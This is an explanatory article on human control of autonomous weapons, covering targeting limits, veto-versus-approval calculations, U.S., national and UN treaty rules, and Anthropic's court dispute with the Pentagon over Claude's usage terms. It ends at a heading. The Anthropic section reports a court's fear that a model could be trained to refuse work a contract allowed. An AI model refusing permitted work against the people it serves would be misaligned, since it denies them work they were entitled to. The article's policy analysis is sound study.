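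A limit on the **number of attacks** caps the damage from a repeated error but does not prevent the first error. If the software mistakes a certain kind of tractor for a troop carrier, a drone with four missiles may destroy four tractors, while a drone with one warhead can destroy only one. The limit has to apply to the whole operation, because fifty drones with one warhead each can make the same mistake fifty times.

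**Presence of civilians.** Using a weapon only in areas without civilians makes a recognition error much less likely to kill one. The commander also has much less need to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which software can't do. According to the ICRC, armed forces use most of today's autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or where barriers or other measures keep them out. But this limit doesn't protect soldiers who have surrendered. It also depends on the staff knowing whether civilians are present, and they may not have seen a family sheltering in a cellar.

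**Deactivation** is the only one of the six that lets a person respond to an event nobody anticipated. It fails if the operator doesn't notice the event in time or has no link to the drone.

The limits work best in combination, because some make up for the failures of others. For example, if the software confuses tractors with tanks, the error is harmless in a square that contains no tractors.

### An ambulance, a surrender and a moving front

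Twelve minutes into the search, an ambulance enters the square. If it is an ordinary white van, the limit on target type should protect it, provided the software examines shape as well as heat. But armies also use armoured ambulances, some built on the same hull as a troop carrier. A person would recognise one by the red cross on its side, but it would still match a target profile based on shape and heat. The law protects the ambulance from attack, but it belongs to the army, so the staff's check for civilians wouldn't have ruled it out.

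Engineers could train the drone to break off when it sees a red cross, but it might miss one covered in mud or facing away. Planning before launch is the better safeguard. The ICRC says users must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. If the enemy is known to evacuate its wounded along that road in armoured vehicles, the commander should choose a target profile that matches only tanks, or not launch the drone at all.

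In the second variation, a tank stops, its hatches open, and the crew climb out with their hands up. The tank may still be a lawful target, since the enemy could put another crew in it, but it is unlawful to attack the men. All six limits permit the strike unless an operator is watching and can call it off. The ICRC discusses surrender mainly as a reason to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and would still permit those that target tanks, even though tank crews can surrender too.

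Software that recognised surrender would help, but the signals vary. The ICRC notes that states disagree even about the white flag, which France and Belgium treat as a surrender and the United States and Canada as a request to negotiate. A programmer could sensibly make the drone break off its attack whichever meaning was intended. That would give enemy crews a reason to fly white flags they didn't mean, but a deceived drone would miss only one tank.

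Finally, the front line may move. If the commander's own side breaks through, its tanks could enter the square while the drone is still searching. Russia and Ukraine both use the same Soviet tank designs, so a target profile for one could match either side's tanks. The boundary made sense when only the enemy was inside it, but it does not move with the troops. Friendly tanks could carry a transmitter that the drone recognises, if jamming doesn't block it. Otherwise the commander has to halt the advance until the 20 minutes are over or accept a risk to her own crews. If the enemy retreated instead, the drone would search an empty square while its targets were three kilometres away.

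### What the commander knows, and what tight limits cost

Critics object that the drone's commander doesn't know whom she is killing. An artillery officer often doesn't know that either, but she knows where her shells will land and roughly when. The drone's commander knows only that a strike may occur somewhere within four square kilometres in the next 20 minutes.

The operator needs to know whether the object is a lawful target, but she has no legal need to know the names of a tank crew that is still fighting. Limits set in advance can't fully settle whether a target is lawful because, as Sari points out, there is no particular object to check at activation. He adds in his Lieber Institute post that if only people could make legal determinations, and they had to make them before activation, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC doesn't accept.

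Tight limits can reduce this problem but not remove it, and they protect people best when they leave the software the least choice. If the staff have just examined the whole square and found three vehicles, all enemy tanks, a drone that attacks within a minute will almost certainly hit one of them. The commander has then come close to designating the targets herself.

That is also the military objection. Hepworth and colleagues find it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict them to meet the requirements of human control. A simple calculation shows how much a tight limit might cost. If the square has sides of length *s*, and a car can travel a distance *r* before the time runs out, then any car that could enter the square must start within an area of

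*s*² + 4*sr* + π*r*².

Assume that cars travel at 40 km/h, that an enemy armoured vehicle appears in the square once every 30 minutes on average, and that the drone always detects it. The chance of finding a target within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/30).

| Time limit | Distance a car could cover | Area from which a car could arrive | Chance of finding a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 13.3 km | 669 km² | 49% |
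| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 197 km² | 28% |
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 66 km² | 15% |

The areas are upper limits, because cars keep to roads and most are going somewhere else. Cutting the time from 20 minutes to five reduces the area the staff need to watch by about 90%, but it also reduces the chance of finding a target by about two-thirds. Shrinking the square reduces the area to watch by much less when arrivals are fast. With sides of one kilometre and the original 20 minutes, a car could still reach the square from anywhere in an area of 613 km².

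The commander can recover most of the lost chances to find a target by permitting attacks for a short period at a time. Four five-minute searches together have the same 49% chance of finding a target as one 20-minute search, and her staff can check the area again before each one. The drone would need a signal to continue after every five minutes and would stop attacking without one, so that it does not attack on old information. This takes more work, and jamming could end the search early.

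The military objection is right that tight limits have a drawback, but its size varies. In a desert where the staff can see every road for 20 km, the full 20 minutes may be safe, while near a town five may be too long. The objection is an argument against setting one fixed limit for every operation. The United States makes the same complaint about fixed standards of control. But the objection doesn't show that a commander can do without limits suited to the place.

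### Whether a veto can replace approval

Armies often offer a compromise in which the operator can veto a shot instead of confirming each one. According to ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, the operator needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a communication link or physical control to do it with. Even with all three, the paper calls such supervision "not a panacea", partly because of automation bias.

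If any of those conditions fails, the strike goes ahead. Suppose the radio link works 90% of the time, the operator is paying attention 80% of the time, and when both conditions hold he recognises 70% of the software's mistakes. If these chances are independent, he vetoes 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, of the wrong strikes, and the other half go ahead. If the weapon instead needs his approval, a wrong strike goes ahead only when the link works, he is paying attention and he misses the mistake, so about 22% of the wrong strikes go ahead.

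Requiring approval also keeps the weapon from firing at proper targets when nobody answers. The next table compares the two rules with a good link and with one that jamming has reduced to 20%. It assumes that the operator never rejects a proper target.

| Radio link works | Rule | Wrong strikes that go ahead, per 100 mistakes | Proper targets lost, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | Approval | 22 | 28 |
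| 90% of the time | Veto | 50 | 0 |
| 20% of the time | Approval | 5 | 84 |
| 20% of the time | Veto | 89 | 0 |

With a perfect link and a fully attentive operator, the two rules would give the same result, and 30 of every 100 mistakes would go ahead under either. The crew of a ship's defensive gun can come fairly close to these conditions when they are alert and have time to act, because they sit near the gun and need no radio link. An attack they fail to stop usually destroys a missile. The ICRC reports that human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time, and that many of these weapons are fixed in place. Experience with vetoes therefore comes mostly from favourable conditions.

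The calculation may even overstate how well a veto works, because it assumes that the operator is equally alert under both rules. An operator who must approve each strike has to look at the picture first, while one with a veto can go for hours without doing anything and may be supervising ten drones at once.

A veto is least reliable on a jammed front, which is where armies have the most reason to want autonomous drones. Requiring approval for each strike would leave the army with hardly any strikes there. If the commander uses the armoured-vehicle drone there at all, the protection has to come from the type of target, the area, the time, the number of attacks and the absence of civilians. She may as well keep the veto, since it doesn't block strikes when the link fails, but she should set the other five limits as if nobody will be able to use it.

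## What military and national rules require

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its rules on autonomous weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Neither version required a person to approve each target, although American officials often say that a human is always in the loop. A commander who sets limits on a drone before launch and then lets it pick its own targets can comply with the directive.

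### The judgment standard

The central rule in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version used the same phrase. The glossary does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper, the American government explained that the phrase requires people to take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. For example, an officer who sends a drone to hunt tanks in a chosen area for 20 minutes has made those decisions, even without seeing any of the tanks.

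The rule closest to a confirmation requirement applies when a weapon reaches its limits. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other constraints that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. For example, a drone that has lost its radio link can attack a tank inside the search area without further input, but it must break off if the tank leaves the area, even if the commander would have wanted it to continue.

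The directive also requires controls to be readily understandable to trained operators, show the state of the system, and make clear how to switch functions on and off. These rules would help someone who confirms targets or supervises a weapon, but they don't require anyone to do either.

### Testing without a pass mark

Weapons must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. After a weapon enters service, the Pentagon must check that software changes have not weakened its safety features and watch for changes in its surroundings that call for new tests. The error rate of the Felixer, the device that poisons feral cats, varied with its settings and with the animals nearby, so checks like these are sensible.

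The directive sets no numerical limit on errors. It leaves minimum standards of reliability to the under secretary for research and engineering. Minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and under the glossary definition this does not require avoiding all risk by never attacking. That is reasonable, because a weapon that never fires has no use. But the Pentagon decides what is acceptable, and there is no published figure that outsiders can hold it to.

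### The senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

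At the first review, officials check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have made a preliminary assessment. By the second review, tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version.

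Four classes of weapon don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, by attacking equipment and not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that attack equipment to defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, a class that the 2023 revision added
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

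The next table applies these rules to weapons like those in earlier sections.

| Weapon | Class | Senior review | Must a person choose or approve the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that steers itself to a truck its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No | Yes, by choosing it |
| Ship's gun that fires at missiles while its crew can stop it | Supervised autonomous | No | No |
| Sentry gun that fires at people while a guard can stop it | Supervised autonomous | Yes | No |
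| Drone that hunts tanks in a set area without a radio link | Autonomous | Yes | No |

The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one whose targets a person chooses, and that definition is the only reason a person must choose them. An army that doesn't want a person to choose the targets can develop the weapon as an autonomous one and seek approval.

The directive always requires the review for a weapon that picks out individual people and can injure them, but it doesn't ban such weapons, whereas the ICRC would. The exemptions for weapons that target equipment can also cover weapons that kill. For example, a crewed speedboat attacking a warship is presumably equipment, and a gun that destroys it will probably kill the people aboard.

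The 2012 version also required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles so that, if they lost communications, as they might under jamming, they would not attack targets that no operator had selected. The 2023 version omits this rule. The practical difference may be small, because a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode and therefore needs the review.

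The directive is internal policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. American forces must still follow it. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. That waiver does not cover the testing rules or the judgment standard, and the Pentagon cannot waive the law of war.

### "Always in the loop"

A Pentagon official's assurance to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop covered only "critical operational decisions". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* also quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

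Both statements may be accurate about how American officers choose targets for air strikes today, but neither describes a rule. The first doesn't specify which decisions are critical, and it can't cover the Phalanx in automatic mode. The second is compatible with the judgment standard, which allows a commander to exercise her judgment entirely before launch. The officials did not promise in either statement that a person will approve each strike.

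### NSPM-11 and the missing update

The directive may already have changed. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (formerly the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to issue an updated directive and required him to review it every year. The deadline fell by 28 September.

No updated text appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have withheld the update, as it did with the April targeting doctrine. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires it to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and to explain why, so some members of Congress may know more than the public does. The 2023 version remains the best public guide.

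The memorandum gives some hints about the update. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as being able to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". That is closer to supervision than to human confirmation. A weapon would meet the definition if a person could watch it and stop it, and might meet it if someone could only correct the software after a wrong strike. The update must also make sure that AI systems respect the chain of command, but an officer can lawfully order a drone launch without knowing which tank the drone will hit.

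In his memorandum, Trump complains that earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy", and the senior review is an obvious process to scale back. But he also criticises rival countries for using AI with little regard for human oversight. Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions needed updating. A modest revision could, for example, settle whether a swarm that chases tanks that have scattered is still attacking the group an operator selected.

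The memorandum also rescinds its 2024 predecessor "and associated guidance". A Biden administration framework, published alongside that predecessor, barred agencies from removing the human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. If the framework counts as associated guidance, the memorandum has cancelled one of the few American rules requiring a human in a particular decision, though other nuclear policies may still require one.

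### Anthropic's refusal

The most public argument over these rules has been about the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the language model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not treat those terms as a security risk when it cleared Anthropic for classified work or when it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

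In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's main reason was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. That reason could stop applying if models become reliable enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail and did not mean to second-guess military expertise. The company also argued that giving up limits it considered essential would betray its founding purpose.

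Hegseth argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces fight. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had not raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. That would be unworkable in his example, in which the United States has 90 seconds to stop a missile.

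The two men's accounts of the company's demands differ. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any part in operational decisions beyond its usage terms. Amodei has said the exceptions concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

Neither the law of war nor Directive 3000.09 requires a person to approve each target, so an "any lawful use" clause would let the Pentagon put Claude in a weapon that attacks without human confirmation, if the weapon passed its legal review. Anthropic's terms would have kept Claude out of such a weapon. They were stricter than American rules on this point, so the Pentagon's assurance that it obeys the law did not resolve the company's concern.

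However, the restriction was only a promise. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its terms, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken them.

### The measures against Anthropic and the court cases

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. That afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and he formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Michael, still negotiating, wrote to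 Amodei that "we are very close here".

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California on 26 March. She decided the case in its favour on 27 August, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation broke the statute, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. She rejected a separate claim that the government had violated the separation of powers.

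The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April three judges refused to suspend the designation under the second statute, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September the same judges upheld it 2–1. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute covers "any person" who may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

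Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have read "manipulate," like the words around it, to cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading lets the government designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

The courts' findings about the technology are compatible. The California court examined whether Anthropic could interfere with a model the Pentagon already had, and the Washington court examined what the company trains into a model before delivery. A model that nobody can alter from outside may still refuse a task because of its training, which matters to a commander who depends on it. The courts' findings about motive are harder to reconcile. The California court found that the government had punished criticism, while the majority in Washington saw a contract dispute with no causal link to Anthropic's advocacy.

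On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed several earlier rulings in favour of the executive. For now, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but the Washington ruling does not bar it from the rest of the government.

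Neither court decided whether a person must approve a lethal strike. The California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier, so even if Anthropic wins in both courts, the Pentagon can buy a model from a company with no such restriction.

NSPM-11 makes it riskier for other companies to copy Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which the forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. It is unclear whether a usage term counts as preventing use, since it does not physically stop anything. But a supplier that wants to forbid killing without human confirmation now has to consider that it may lose its contracts.

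### Congress and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Congress could require human confirmation by law, so that neither the Pentagon nor a supplier could negotiate it away. Its known proposals for fiscal year 2027 are more modest. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would let the Pentagon write its own guidelines for targeting AI, and those guidelines could require as little as the current directive does. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Those reports could provide some of the missing evidence on how often these systems fail.

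It isn't clear whether either proposal will become law. The five-second minimum for a human decision would go further than both, but it is an advocacy group's proposal.

Congress also has to decide whether to authorise a new military command for drones and robots. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, an internal memorandum of 30 November sets the timetable. Officials are to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, the Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin limited operations by 1 October 2027. If Congress passes no legislation, the officials in charge expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

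Despite its name, the command may have little to do with autonomous weapons at first. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap "unmanned capabilities" quickly, and an unmanned drone can still have a remote pilot who chooses every target. The directive also applies to combatant commands, which need the senior officials' approval to modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exempt classes. In the longer run, though, the commander will have a strong reason to ask for weapons that need fewer operators, because great numbers of drones would otherwise require great numbers of operators.

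### Ukraine, Britain, China, Russia and Israel

The law of war binds all five of these countries and the United States. What their own policies add varies a good deal.

| Country or rule | What it asks of people | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 | General judgment, with supervision or choice of targets for some classes | Internal policy |
| United States, NSPM-11 | An ability to monitor and correct AI systems | Presidential order to agencies, which private parties can't enforce in court |
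| Ukraine | Confirmation of the attack, by press accounts | Unclear |
| Britain | Supervision, or limits set in advance | Ministry policy |
| China | Human control, with the power to suspend a weapon | Diplomatic statement |
| Russia | Human control in a form the state chooses | Ministry policy |
| Israel | Human examination of targets that software proposes | Internal army directives |

**Ukraine** reportedly bans AI from making the final decision to attack, which would be the strictest rule of the five. The ban presumably means that a person must choose the target before the software takes over. It can't require a person to control the last seconds of every flight, because that would rule out terminal guidance.

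The ban's wording and exceptions are hard to establish without a published order. Reported trials of self-targeting systems in Crimea suggest that tests are exempt, and reported talks about relaxing the ban suggest that it could change quickly.

**Britain** set out its position in 2022 in a Ministry of Defence policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which Parliament has not made law. The policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry says this could mean supervising the weapon in real time or controlling it through limits on how it operates. A drone that hunts tanks in a set area for 20 minutes could therefore be acceptable without anyone confirming its targets. The policy is slightly more definite than the American standard because it names two ways to comply, but it too leaves the ministry to judge what suits the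 context.

In a 2021 position paper on military AI, **China** said that weapons should stay under human control and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. Under this standard, a person must be able to stop a weapon but does not have to approve each kill. The paper is addressed to other governments and does not show what orders Chinese troops have. At talks in Geneva, China has also supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify.

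**Russia**'s defence ministry adopted a concept for weapons with AI in 2022. The government says that people must keep control of such weapons, but that each state should decide how. An army could meet that requirement by having a person approve each target or only order the launch. If the Ukrainian investigators are right about the Zaporizhzhia drone, Russian forces already use weapons that choose the exact object to attack after the last human decision.

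**Israel** does not appear to have published a general directive on autonomous weapons. Its army says that analysts must independently examine each target suggested by the intelligence software it uses for decision support. How thorough those checks were in Gaza is disputed. Some Israeli-made weapons also operate without such a check. For example, nobody examines the particular radar before a Harpy dives on it.

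## The treaty talks and the positions of states

Each of these governments can change its own policy, and its policy doesn't bind other states. A treaty could set a common rule. States have discussed one in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to work on it for two more years without deciding whether the result will be legally binding.

### How the CCW decides

The CCW, adopted in 1980, is a framework treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Rules on autonomous weapons would probably become another protocol. Each state chooses which protocols to accept, so a new one would bind only the states that joined it.

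The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, including one to negotiate a ban. More often, a reluctant state bargains, and the others weaken the proposal until that state stops objecting, though it can still decline to join the resulting protocol.

Diplomats and experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, when the parties set up the formal group of government experts. The group later agreed on 11 guiding principles. At the 2021 Review Conference, Russia, the United States and others opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, so the group continued its talks (News, *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots*, 2021). In 2023 the parties asked it to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", leaving open whether the instrument would be binding. The group, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, spent 30 days of formal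 meetings on this task between 2024 and 2026.

### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts the rest. The first kind is unpredictable weapons, whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. The second is weapons aimed at people, which the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes as "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or as having a target profile that otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty.

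The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. Even in trenches with no civilians for miles around, soldiers get wounded or surrender, and the ICRC is concerned about them too. It also fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire the weapons, and that police forces would adopt them even though human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort.

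The remaining autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. The chair's December 2025 draft included this limit, but the July 2026 draft did not.

### A tank, a fuel depot and a rifle

Under the ICRC's proposal, an autonomous weapon could attack a tank with a crew of four, and all four might die. The weapon's target profile would match the tank whether or not anyone was inside. The rule makes mistakes less likely, because civilians seldom drive tanks. It does much less to address the objection that a machine should not choose who dies, since choosing an occupied tank also means attacking the people inside. The distinction between people and objects is therefore easier to defend as a way to prevent errors than as a way to respect soldiers.

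An army's fuel depot is also an object, and usually a military one by nature. Its civilian workers do not become lawful targets by working there, so the attacker must weigh their likely deaths against the military advantage. There might be two workers there at three in the morning and forty at noon. A target profile for fuel tanks does not account for that difference, so a rule against targeting people would not protect the workers. However, a depot doesn't move, so a commander can designate it before launch and choose the hour of the attack.

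The limit to objectives that are military "by nature" would rule out an autonomous attack on a civilian petrol station, such as the one Russia apparently attempted in Zaporizhzhia, even if the station supplied an army.

A rifle is the hardest of the three. A manufacturer could train a drone to recognise rifles and claim that it attacks only objects. The ICRC would presumably answer that a rifle held at chest height represents a person. The manufacturer could reply that the drone's target profile would also match a rifle leaning against a wall, just as a tank profile matches an empty tank. So asking whether the weapon would attack the object with nobody there doesn't distinguish rifles from tanks.

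A better test would be whether the weapon can hit the object without hitting the person. A missile can sometimes disable a tank and leave its crew alive, but a drone that explodes against a rifle on someone's shoulder also hits that person. Negotiators could deal with this by treating anything a person carries or wears as part of that person. The restriction to military objectives would also help protect farmers and hunters who carry rifles. It would help even more with motorcycles, which are seldom military by nature and which a rule on carried or worn objects would not cover.

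### What the experts agreed in September

The expert group adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September, although the report is officially dated 4 September. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair had proposed on 4 September to "stop the clock" and reconvene that evening.

The chair summarised the text, which is not binding, a week later at a meeting to prepare for the Review Conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, the text defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms that the law of war applies to them. It contains prohibitions and regulations, measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and measures on accountability. It also requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that the weapons' use complies with the law that applies in armed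 conflict.

By these accounts, the text does not require a person to approve each target. Italy's delegate said that people can exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". Under that reading, a commander could set limits on a drone before launch and let its software choose the target. Türkiye stated for the record that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control.

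Even the position of the word "human" was contentious. Human Rights Watch urged states to attach it to both "control" and "judgment" in a statement delivered on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Afterwards, delegates from the United States, Brazil and Norway spoke of "control and human judgment". A government could argue from that phrase that an automatic boundary in the software counts as control.

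The earlier draft was more specific about what control involves. It listed a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks, and a means of deactivating the weapon, and it allowed only humans to change the weapon's targets and mission. Norway's delegate said that the later text kept some basic measures but dropped the requirement for a person to authorise significant changes to the mission or targets. The ICRC's delegate complained that the text restates general principles where users need operational guidance.

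Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states also removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, and weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The organisation says that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria's delegate blamed "a few delegations" for last-minute deletions. The American delegate called the session a success but said it had left too little time for some topics, including when to review a modified weapon again.

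The loss of the separate ban on unpredictable weapons matters most for indirect control. A commander who controls a drone only by setting its limits before launch has to know how it will behave within them. The chair said the remaining measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances. That requirement partly makes up for the missing ban, but the ICRC still regretted its absence, since the ban had broad support.

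### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for states to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. A News cites the ICRC's figure of 163 states in support, but does not give the number of votes against or abstentions. The UN has 193 members, so at most 30 voted against, abstained or did not vote. The equivalent resolution in 2025 received 156 votes in the committee and asked only for the expert group to complete its draft "with a view to future negotiations".

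The committee decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution there, but its resolutions do not oblige anyone to negotiate. The CCW has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states are outside it and had no say in the decision that followed in Geneva. The other counts also suggest that supporting a resolution on "an instrument" is a weaker commitment than supporting a binding treaty.

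| Date and forum | What states supported | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, expert group | Negotiating on the basis of the chair's draft | 42 |
| September 2026, expert group | Moving to negotiations | 76, including 70 CCW parties |
| October 2026, First Committee | A resolution calling for negotiation of an instrument | 163 |
| November 2026, Review Conference | A treaty, by Stop Killer Robots' count | More than 95 |

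The Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding instrument. Campaigners wanted the negotiations to take one year, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed negotiating a binding instrument. According to Infocom, diplomats said Russian objections to the rules of procedure had already led to some formal sessions being cancelled. Procedural disputes prevented the conference from carrying out its planned review of the convention itself.

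The talks ended early on Saturday 21 November. The parties gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, A News reports.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The talks have made some progress, because the group must now develop an instrument rather than just its elements. But the 2028 decision will also need consensus, so the states that refused a binding treaty in 2026 can refuse it again.

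### Why states disagree

Austria argues that without common rules, "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law of war. Differences between American, British and Russian policy lend this argument some support. New Zealand wants lasting common obligations. According to ThePrint, In den Bosch told reporters that some states also see a gap in accountability, because the law of war places duties on states and people, not machines.

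Russia says that the law already applies in full and that it has heard no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also thinks autonomous weapons can reduce the harm war does. The United States prefers national guidelines, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In September its delegate asked for several more years of work on how existing rules apply, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 is made, opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

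Attacking civilians with any weapon is already illegal, as these governments say. But lawyers disagree about whether software may verify a target and when a human must judge an attack, so repeating that the law applies does not settle what it requires. Guidelines could settle this if states adopted the same ones, but that is unlikely because Russia insists that each state choose its own form of control.

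Several governments take positions in between. France was willing to accept a mandate to negotiate but would settle for another that everyone could support. Switzerland and Norway want binding rules combined with non-binding guidance. India values the September text but asked for more time to deliberate, because it does not want to stigmatise a developing technology and says states face different security threats. China said only that the next mandate should be acceptable to all. Singapore also hopes for binding rules but warns that a premature treaty would hardly be effective without the states that develop and use these weapons.

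Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua, which cites the Guardian. Although Ukraine is testing weapons that select their own targets, it has an interest in rules that would also restrict Russia.

### Whether anyone could check

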